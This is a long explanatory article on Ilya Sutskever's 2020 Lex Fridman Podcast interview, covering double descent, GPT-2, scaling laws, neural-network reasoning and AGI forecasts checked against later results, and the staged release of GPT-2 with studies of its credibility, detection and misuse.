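# Ilya Sutskever on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020: scaling, GPT-2 and AGI

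## The interview and its explanation of why large neural networks work

*Ilya Sutskever* is episode 94 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series about artificial intelligence hosted by the AI researcher Lex Fridman. The episode runs for a little over an hour and a half. Fridman published it on 8 May 2020, but the conversation took place some months earlier. He says in his introduction that they spoke before the outbreak of the pandemic, and Sutskever mentions "our systems of January 2020".

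By 2020, Sutskever was one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. He had co-written the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition program that won much of the field over to neural networks. He had also co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its chief scientist. He left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) the next month. He said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By August 2026, SSI had raised $7 billion and might soon show its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

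Much of the interview's first hour concerns why deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, works at all. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts these weights, the network's parameters, to reduce a cost function, which measures how badly the network is doing. Sutskever called the cost function "the big idea". An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers to find which way to adjust each parameter to lower the cost. Sutskever said he would not bet against cost functions, though he could think of systems without a clear one, such as a pair of networks in which one produces fake images and the other sorts fakes from real ones.

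Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring the results of its actions, and the rule that gives the scores is the reward function. In a game of Go, the score may come only at the end, so many RL systems also learn a value function, which estimates along the way how well things will turn out. Later in the interview, Sutskever used "value function" more loosely, to mean a reward function that a system has learned. He thought RL had a great deal in common with work on images and language because it used the same networks and adjusted them in much the same way. The main difference he saw was that an RL system's actions change what it observes next, so its data keep changing.

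### From a ten-layer network to AlexNet

Sutskever dated his conviction to about 2010 or 2011, when he connected two facts. One was that in 2010 James Martens had invented a training method and used it to train all the layers of a ten-layer network together from scratch, which few people at the time thought was possible.

The other fact is that the brain's neurons are slow. A neuron fires perhaps ten times in 100 milliseconds, yet a person can recognise an object in that time. So the brain does this in about ten sequential steps, and a ten-layer network also computes in ten steps. A big enough network of that depth should therefore be able to recognise objects too, if someone could find the right parameters.

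Sutskever acknowledged on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this argument is rough. It gives some reason to think that a suitable network exists, but no reason to think that training will find it, so he needed Martens's result for that. The argument also treats an artificial unit as a fair stand-in for a biological neuron. Sutskever assumed the two were alike because they look alike if you squint.

Sutskever did doubt whether there would be enough compute, the amount of calculation needed for training. Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow student at the University of Toronto, removed that doubt by writing very fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Sutskever, Krizhevsky and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, then entered ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

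AlexNet had eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, and was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. The contest allowed five guesses per picture. AlexNet's entry missed the right category on 15.3% of the test pictures and the runner-up on 26.2%, a large margin in a field used to small annual gains.

Sutskever said the ideas needed for large neural networks already existed, but the field had lacked labelled data, compute and the conviction that combining the two with existing methods would work. He said it had been rational to think neural networks had no traction, because they had not been the best method for pretty much anything. Nobody could settle the argument either way, he said, because no benchmark was hard enough for a good score to prove something. Once ImageNet existed, a system could produce what he called "undeniable evidence", and the debate moved forward.

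The point about benchmarks seems right to methodologists and engineers because sceptics can dispute a theory for decades, but not a test score that their own methods cannot match. Conviction is harder to judge as a cause, because people remember it when the research succeeds, and many researchers have held equally firm convictions about methods that failed.

### Double descent

Sutskever also recalled a theory from those days that a network will not overfit if it has more data than parameters. AlexNet had about 50 parameters for every photograph, but it still did well when trained with shifted and mirrored copies added to the data. By 2020 he called the theory "very incomplete".

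A model overfits when it has enough freedom to fit every quirk and mistake in its training data and then does badly on new data. According to textbook statistics, larger models should generalize worse past some point, but practitioners kept finding that larger networks did better. Sutskever had just co-written a paper on this conflict, and Fridman asked him to explain it.

Double descent is a pattern in how a neural network's error on new test data changes with the network's size. When networks of increasing size are each trained to completion on the same data, the test error drops fast at first, then rises. It peaks around the size where the network first reaches zero error on its training data, then falls again as the network gets larger.

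Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues produced the bump in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave 15% of the training pictures a random wrong label and trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, ranging from very narrow to the standard width. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, with 4,000 passes through the data each time. As width increased, the test error fell, rose to a peak where the networks could only just fit the bad labels, and fell again up to the standard width.

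In their translation experiment, increasing the number of German–English training samples from 4,000 to 18,000 made the test results worse for some mid-sized networks. Fitting more data takes a larger network, so the bump shifts toward larger networks and can affect some that it didn't affect before.

Nakkiran and colleagues replaced size, which is not quite the right quantity for the horizontal axis, with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples on which a given training procedure can get the average training error down to roughly zero (in practice they used a cut-off of 0.1). The bump appears where this number is close to the number of examples in the training set. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a single large network can pass over the bump during one training run, with its test error falling, rising and falling again. They acknowledged that they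 had no principled way to choose the cut-off and could not predict how wide the bump would be.

Sutskever explains why large neural networks work by asking the listener to pretend that everything is linear. When a model has exactly as many parameters as there are data points, only one setting of the parameters fits, and a small change in the data can change that setting greatly. When there are far more parameters than data points, a whole space of settings fits perfectly, and training tends to land near the one with the smallest weights, which changes very little when the data change slightly.

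A small example shows the effect. A model predicts a label by multiplying one feature by a weight, and its only data point has a feature of 0.1. If the true weight is 1, the label should be 0.1. If the label is wrongly recorded as 0.2, the only weight that fits is 2, so an error of 0.1 in the label changes the weight by 1.

If the model gets a second feature, of size 1.0 and with its own weight, any pair of weights fits as long as 0.1 × (first weight) + 1.0 × (second weight) equals the label. The smallest such pair is the label times (0.1, 1.0), divided by 0.1² + 1.0² = 1.01. The same error of 0.1 now moves the first weight by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.099, a combined distance of about 0.1, so the extra parameter makes the model ten times less sensitive to the error.

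A steady solution can still be wrong, however. If the first feature was the one that mattered, this solution gives nearly all the credit to the wrong one. The second descent helps only if the solution that training tends to find happens to be close to the truth.

Commenters on the paper's blog version disputed this very point. In *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) fitted curves to noisy points from a cubic equation. A curve with just enough freedom to pass through every point matched the true cubic terribly, but one of degree 1,000 passed through every point and stayed close to the cubic. A reader replied that the scaling of the terms had implicitly favoured simple curves, and that with a more even scaling the high-degree curve overfitted badly. The authors tried this and agreed that the choice of scaling mattered a lot. Their own rescaled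 curve was fairly smooth with sharp local spikes, and it still did much better than the curve that could barely fit the points.

This behavior also occurs outside neural networks. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same peak in one of the oldest methods in statistics, this time with the number of parameters fixed and the amount of data growing. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the phenomenon to about three decades before the recent interest in it.

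Sutskever said that double descent occurs in "pretty much all practical deep learning systems", a stronger claim than his own paper's evidence supports. When ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, their test error showed a plateau and no real peak. Some other experiments with clean data, including translation, did show a peak.

He also stressed that the bump almost completely disappears with early stopping, the common practice of checking a network on held-out data during training and quitting once the results get worse. The paper has at least one exception, ResNets on a harder set of photographs called CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical relevance of the whole effect, since it generally does not show up in studies of how language models improve with size. Double descent is therefore good evidence that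 a huge number of parameters need not ruin a model, but a much weaker guide to what an engineer will see in everyday work.

### A large circuit with little information in it

Fridman then brought up an older phrase of Sutskever's, that neural networks are a search for small circuits. The idea behind it comes from the theory of computation. If you could find the shortest program that outputs all your data, Sutskever said, you could use it to make the best possible predictions. Take a million digits that go 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A program that lists them all is very long and gives no clue about the next digit. A program that repeats "01" half a million times is tiny, and it has caught the pattern. (The classic theorem, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, combines all the programs that fit and counts the short ones more heavily, so Sutskever's version simplifies a little.)

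No procedure can find the shortest program in general, however much compute it has. Ruling out every shorter candidate would require knowing which of them ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Sutskever describes neural networks as the next best thing that works in practice. Backpropagation can find a circuit that fits the data, even if it cannot find the shortest program.

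On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Sutskever corrected his earlier description of neural networks as small circuits, since the ones that worked best were large. He now spoke of a "large circuit whose weights contain a small amount of information". He pictured training as slowly transferring information from the data into the parameters, though somehow not very much of it ends up there. That would explain why such networks generalize.

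Sixty million weights can hold little information if most of them do not need to be exact. When many settings work equally well, a rough description of the weights is enough, and it is short. "Little" is also relative to the size of the network. To reproduce 15% wrong labels on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, a network has to store which labels are wrong and what they are, which takes about 54,000 bits. A standard ResNet18 has some 11 million parameters, so the memorised noise takes about one bit for every 200 of them.

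Sutskever said this was what he thought was going on, but cited no measurement. Later work gives it some support. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that on the second descent, larger models fit the data about as well as smaller ones and can be more compressible, as his amended phrase implies. This does not explain why training arrives at compressible solutions, and Nakkiran and colleagues had admitted in 2019 that they did not know why.

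### GPT-2

OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, was a widely discussed large neural network in early 2020. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Sutskever explained why it needs to be large. A small model first learns surface patterns, such as the spaces between words or the capital letter after a full stop, and then common words, spelling and grammar. Learning meaning and facts becomes worthwhile only after the model has run out of these easier gains, and it takes more parameters.

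His evidence was an earlier OpenAI experiment with a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. A 500-cell version showed no sign of tracking whether a reviewer was happy, but a 4,000-cell version had a unit that did. This is one fairly simple aspect of meaning, and Sutskever claimed only "partial semantic understanding" for the larger models.

GPT-2 is a transformer, a design that Sutskever called the most important recent advance in network architecture. He attributed its success to a combination of three features. It uses attention, which lets the network draw on whichever earlier words are relevant to the one it is predicting. It runs very fast on GPUs. It is also not recurrent, unlike older language networks that read a text one step at a time and carried a memory forward, which made them in effect very deep and hard to train.

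*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which lists Sutskever last of six authors, describes GPT-2. The largest version has 1,542 million parameters in 48 layers. It can process 1,024 tokens at a time, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. Little of this was new; OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data.

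The training text came from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. The team included only links with a score of at least 3, a simple sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, they had slightly more than 8 million documents.

Sutskever told Fridman that this came to about 40 billion tokens, which is almost certainly a slip. Radford and colleagues give the size as 40 gigabytes, or 40 billion bytes. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so the true figure is nearer 10 billion tokens.

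They trained four sizes of the model on the same text, which makes the effect of size easy to see. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read well back. The smallest model got 46% right, the next two 55% and 60%, and the largest 63%, against a previous best of 59%. (The paper puts the two smallest models at 117 and 345 million parameters; OpenAI later said that its original counts were wrong.)

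Even the largest of the four GPT-2 models underfitted its training text, and its predictions on held-out text were still improving when training stopped. GPT-2 was therefore on the first slope of the double-descent graph, far from the bump. Statisticians and deep-learning engineers agree that a larger model should do better on that slope.

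## His predictions about scaling, reasoning and AGI, checked against later results

### Scaling

When Fridman asked whether bigger models would keep giving better results in language, Sutskever answered "Probably". He was more confident about deep learning in general, saying that researchers were still "massively underestimating" it because every year they thought it had gone as far as it could, and then it went further.

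He expected gains in language because he thought a next-word predictor would run out of spelling and syntax to learn and have to move on to meaning. The Amazon-review experiment he cited was stronger evidence for this than he made it sound. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, describes a network of 4,096 cells trained on 82 million reviews, one character at a time, without labels showing which were positive. One cell came to track sentiment so closely that its value alone sorted film reviews from another website into positive and negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that cell at one extreme or the other made the network generate positive or negative reviews, so the network was using the cell to choose its words.

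Reviews are a favourable case, though, because a reviewer's mood affects many of the words that follow. Tracking mood therefore improves a network's predictions a lot, more than tracking most other kinds of meaning would. Comparing a network of 500 cells with one of 4,000 also can't show how much larger a model must be to learn the next kind of meaning.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues supplied a proper curve in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which came out in January 2020, about when Sutskever and Fridman spoke. Most of them worked at OpenAI, so he had probably seen it. They trained language models with anywhere from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. When neither data nor compute was the limit, the loss followed a simple rule:

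loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The loss is proportional to N to the power of −0.076, where N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Doubling N lowers the loss by only about 5%, but the rule held across the whole range of model sizes.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. Since 117 to the power of −0.076 is about 0.70, the rule predicts a loss about 30% lower, falling from 2.30 to 1.60. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a loss of 2.30 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of 10%, and a loss of 1.60 means 20%.

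Brown, Mann and colleagues, including Sutskever, published GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* on 28 May 2020, twenty days after the episode came out. As they added compute, the loss stayed close to the predicted trend. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word, GPT-2 had scored 63%. GPT-3 scored 76%, or 86% when the prompt included worked examples. It could also add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a smaller version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of these sums right. This is the pattern Sutskever had described, with new skills appearing as the easier gains run out, though the formula that predicts the loss doesn't predict which skill will come next.

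"Probably" was thus too cautious about the next step. But the rule applies only when there is enough data, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this condition mattered more than people had thought. They found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so making models bigger now meant finding far more text. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Their own model had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat GPT-3.

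### Whether neural networks can reason

Asked whether neural networks could be made to reason, Sutskever said "Why not?" and offered what he called an existence proof. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI lab DeepMind, normally searches through many possible continuations before it moves. Sutskever said its neural network plays Go better than 99.9% of people even without this search. He argued that because Go requires reasoning, this shows that a neural network can reason.

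The figure is plausible. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 3,055 for the network of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, when it played without search. That is close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

Fridman replied that this showed something like reasoning in one constrained environment, and that he wanted to see it "off the board". He thought of reasoning as a kind of search, in which each step builds on the last.

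AlphaGo Zero's network learned from step-by-step search. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and the training procedure then adjusted the network to predict the move that the search favoured and who would win. The network might do this by recognising patterns, much as a strong player sees a good move before working out why it is good.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a similar network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and picked positions with a single best line of play. A simple read-out of the network's internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on the squares of future moves also worsened the network's choice of the current move. The network therefore does at least some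 looking ahead internally, which helps Sutskever's case, but chess is as narrow a setting as Go.

Later work on language models answered Fridman's objection. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. NVIDIA (2026), in a press release about its partnership with SSI, credits Sutskever with leading the research that led to o1. He explained the basic method in a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps to reach a solution. The solution then gets a grade, which serves as the training signal for every step.

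Two of his remarks from 2020 fit later reasoning models well. He thought the networks that would bring breakthroughs in reasoning might look much like existing ones, "maybe a little bit more recurrent". Reasoning models are still mostly transformers, but they read back their own working, which partly serves the purpose that memory did in recurrent networks. He also said that a network solves its training problem in the easiest way available, so it will not reason unless the task requires it. Training on mathematics and code did require it, because guessing rarely works there. Fridman was also right about reasoning in steps, which these models do, unlike a Go network that chooses a move in a single pass.

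Sutskever said he would be impressed by a system that wrote really good code, proved really hard theorems, or found out-of-the-box solutions to open-ended problems. He said that if a system can prove an unproven theorem, it is hard to argue that it doesn't reason.

That test settles the argument, because in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Mowshowitz adds that other proofs have kept coming quickly and that Google is now producing them too.

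"Really good code" is harder to define. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems set at the world finals of the main university programming contest. Two months later, Sutskever told Patel that models can fix a bug by introducing a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first. A contest program only has to pass tests, but good code also has to fit into a larger program that people will keep changing.

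Fridman also wished for a network that knew where it was brilliant and where it was "completely dumb". Sutskever agreed, and hoped that self-awareness would let networks know what they know and choose which skills to improve. This has only partly happened. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. Its forecasts were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. The study left out problems the model didn't expect to solve, so it can't show how the model judges those.

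### Mistakes a person would not make

Later in the interview, Sutskever described another test, which may be harder to pass. He would be very impressed by a system that did an ordinary task, such as translation, and never made a mistake that a person wouldn't make "under any circumstances". He said that systems in 2020 were sometimes more accurate than people but made different mistakes. He guessed that much of the scepticism about deep learning came from seeing those mistakes.

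In November 2025 he still thought models fell short of this bar. He told Patel that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data a model trains on and knows much less, but already "would not make mistakes that our AIs make". The model that keeps swapping one bug for another is a good example, since a programmer would normally notice on the second round. Showing that a system had met the bar would be hard, because the bar covers every circumstance and a test can sample only a few.

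People also make mistakes that models avoid. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement, including how a movement changes a scene. People correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which of two things is closer, but only 71.3% of questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, respectively. (People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the gaps are only indicative.) When a movement changed which object was in front, people were right 54% of the time, and all their wrong answers had been correct before the movement. That error is easy to understand, which may be why people forgive it more readily than a model's.

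### AGI and the missing idea

Fridman asked what it would take to build a system with human-level intelligence. Sutskever said he couldn't be sure, but thought "deep learning plus maybe another small idea". He then changed this to deep learning plus "some ideas", and said one of them would be self-play, where systems improve by competing against similar opponents. He liked self-play because it produces surprising and useful solutions. His examples were AlphaZero, OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which simulated players learned to ride on boxes to get over walls.

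Fridman objected that such results came from simulations. Sutskever pointed to OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to manipulate a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation and could then handle a real one, even when the hand wore a glove or someone prodded it with a stuffed giraffe. He expected this kind of transfer to improve, and gave no date for AGI.

In December 2024, at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, Sutskever said that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, "will unquestionably end". He said that compute keeps growing but "we have but one internet", and called data "the fossil fuel of AI" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He still believed the existing data could take AI further (Low, 2024). He also showed a graph on which human ancestors' brains grew faster relative to their bodies than those of other mammals, and suggested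 that AI, like biology, might find a second way to scale. He expected future systems to reason and act as agents, and so to be less predictable, according to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*.

In the 2025 interview he divided the field's history into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He thought making everything 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform everything. A hundredfold increase is close to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and by the rule of Kaplan and colleagues it would again cut the loss by about 30%. He could therefore accept the rule and still doubt that another such cut would provide what was missing. The rule can't hold forever, because some of what people write next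 is unpredictable.

He thought generalization was missing, and said on Patel's podcast that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he likened today's models to a more extreme version of the first.

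The gap in data is large. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on little text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 model was trained on over 10,000 times as many. One possible explanation is that evolution did most of a child's learning in advance. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming. People also learn those quickly and reliably, and they are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people simply have better machine learning.

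This is a good argument against special-purpose instincts. It is weaker against the idea that evolution tuned a general learning method over all that time, which might be hard to copy. Sutskever himself raised another possible obstacle, that human neurons may do more computing than we think. If so, the similarity between artificial and biological neurons that he relied on in 2010 would be weaker than he assumed.

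Sutskever also came to think less of self-play. He told Patel it was appealing because it can create models from compute alone, which matters if data is the bottleneck. But he said its old form was "too narrow", good for negotiation, conflict and strategy but not much else. He thought it had survived in other forms, such as debates between models or having one model look for mistakes in another's work.

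He now predicted that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or between about 2030 and 2045. He also questioned the term AGI. By the usual definition, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people know rather little and learn what they need as they go.

### "Peter out"

Sutskever's most disputed statement in 2025 was that what AI companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". He immediately added that it would continue to improve, but would not be "it". Many listeners noticed only the first part. Three days after the interview came out, he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) describes this as walking back his comments. That is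 partly fair, because when Patel described the current approach as stalling out, Sutskever accepted the phrase and discussed what stalling out would look like. But he had already made the substance of his later post clear in the interview.

A year later, progress showed no sign of stalling. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that capabilities were advancing "scary fast" and that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they also might not. One reading of 2026 is that Sutskever was wrong, since he had compared models to a student who has memorised all the proof techniques, and such a student would not be expected to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

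The other reading is that 2026 went much as Sutskever predicted in his follow-up. Mathematics suits current training unusually well because a computer can check a proof and give a clear score. Success there needn't carry over to work that is harder to grade. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was intelligent but in many ways less useful than earlier models. Sutskever's complaint was that models need more data than people do to learn, and none of the proofs shows that this has changed.

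The second reading better captures what he meant, but it makes his claim hard to test. He didn't say when the methods he was criticising would "peter out", and companies keep their training methods private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress in 2026 came from those methods rather than new ideas. Read as a warning that returns would soon shrink, his claim has held up poorly so far, but it still stands as a claim about how efficiently models learn. A fair test would measure how much practice a model needs to learn an unfamiliar job.

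Sutskever has, in a way, gone back to scaling. In July 2026 he said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", as NVIDIA announced an investment in the company and access to chips that would increase its compute tenfold. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expected to reach that level within 12 months. NVIDIA did not disclose the amount, though Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. Returning to scale is consistent with what he told Patel, that proving a new idea takes only moderate compute, while building the best system takes much more.

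The deal suggests that SSI believes it has found something that justifies the larger computer. NVIDIA says it invested after getting a rare look at the research, but it also sells the computer, and outsiders can't check the work. Sutskever has said only that the research concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If AI systems become as good at AI research as they now are at mathematics, they could find the missing idea before SSI does. His forecast of 5 to 20 years would then be too long, even if he is right that something is missing.

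## How GPT-2 was released, and his later views on openness

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Sutskever co-wrote, lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media and phishing. Sutskever and his co-authors called the limited release an experiment and said they were not sure it was right. They knew other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

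On the Lex Fridman Podcast a year later, Sutskever said that AI had been in "a state of childhood" and was now entering maturity. Because AI's impact was large and growing, he thought developers should consider a system's effects before releasing it, and should start doing this a little too soon rather than a little too late. He had thought it plausible, though not certain, that people could use something like GPT-2 to make disinformation cheaper.

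He gave no probability, but his argument does not depend on a high one. A company can publish a model later, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. His argument does depend on delay doing little harm, which critics disputed.

### Four models in nine months

Sutskever told Fridman that a staged release "seemed logical", which makes it sound as if OpenAI had planned one from the start. But in February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

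| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, a simple detector, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

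OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train a system of that strength. It also began sharing the two larger versions privately, and four institutions took part. Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the text, and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases.

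*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the terms for OpenAI's partners. They had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside testers in arrangements like this may fear losing access if they share unflattering results, and suggests letting a neutral board choose the testers.

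### Whether readers believed it

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. They picked the three or four most readable of 20 outputs from each size of model. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article. The gap between GPT-2 and real articles was wider in one group of readers that OpenAI cited in August, where 72% found the GPT-2 articles credible and 83% found the real ones credible.

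Picking the best attempts makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a script screened out only obvious faults, such as stray advertisements. Readers' credibility scores, out of 10, were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. Many readers who noticed a factual mistake explained it away because the story seemed plausible.

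OpenAI said the small final step of 0.19 points made it more inclined to release the full model. This difference is a sensible measure of how much harm the full model could add once the 774-million-parameter version was public. But a company that compares each model only with the one before it could keep approving small steps, however large their total became.

The scores also don't measure cost, which was part of Sutskever's worry. Solaiman and colleagues judged that GPT-2 still needed a lot of human oversight to produce convincing messages consistently. If so, it would not yet have saved a propagandist much work.

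### Whether software could detect it

OpenAI's simplest detector used the frequency of words and word pairs. It could distinguish the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time, but the largest model's only 74%, where guessing would score 50%. Limiting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words made its text more predictable and raised these figures to 97% and 93% respectively. A stronger detector, built by retraining another language model, RoBERTa, detected the largest model's text about 95% of the time.

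OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need higher accuracy than this, between 99.9% and 99.99%. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are written by a machine, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 of the machine's posts, but also 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts are flagged wrongly.

A determined user could also make detection harder by training GPT-2 further. The Middlebury researchers did this with white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the model produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing by mistake. Even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would therefore be grounds for suspecting an account, which made detection more promising for finding a campaign than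 for judging a single post.

### Misuse and replications

OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no sign that any of them had written code to carry out a plan. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Sutskever likewise told Fridman that there had been many cool applications and no negative ones "we know of".

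This is weak evidence that GPT-2 was safe to release. The full model had been public for only about two months when he spoke. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups had the most resources to misuse it and were the hardest to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

GPT-2 may also have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI said that only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. A lack of known harm is as consistent with this explanation as with the delay having worked. Nobody released an equally capable model all at once in early 2019, so the delayed release can't be compared with an immediate one.

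By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, published their own version of the full model, partly to show that they could. The delay therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months rather than nine. OpenAI finished its staged release anyway, saying it wanted to give developers of future models a complete test case.

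Some others did follow OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The builders of GROVER also held back their larger models at first. One company's delay can evidently influence others for a while, but it cannot bind those who disagree, and it depends on keeping the model secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its makers began offering access through their own servers.

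### The critics

In February 2019, many language researchers complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype, as Jeremy Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The first complaint weakens the case for fearing misuse, but it is hard to reconcile with GPT-2's record scores on several language tests. A former OpenAI intern who discussed the accusations in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) remembered combing through the output of a 2016 dialogue model for a single good sentence.

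Others objected that withholding the model hindered research. VentureBeat noted that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but said its release strategy "could have been much better". It thought it was risky to hint at dangers without evidence. This criticism was fair in February, since the studies of credibility and detection came later.

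OpenAI answered that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, as researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity already did, and that somebody had to start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on similar grounds. The samples and detectors that OpenAI published in May let outsiders study GPT-2's output, but not the larger models themselves.

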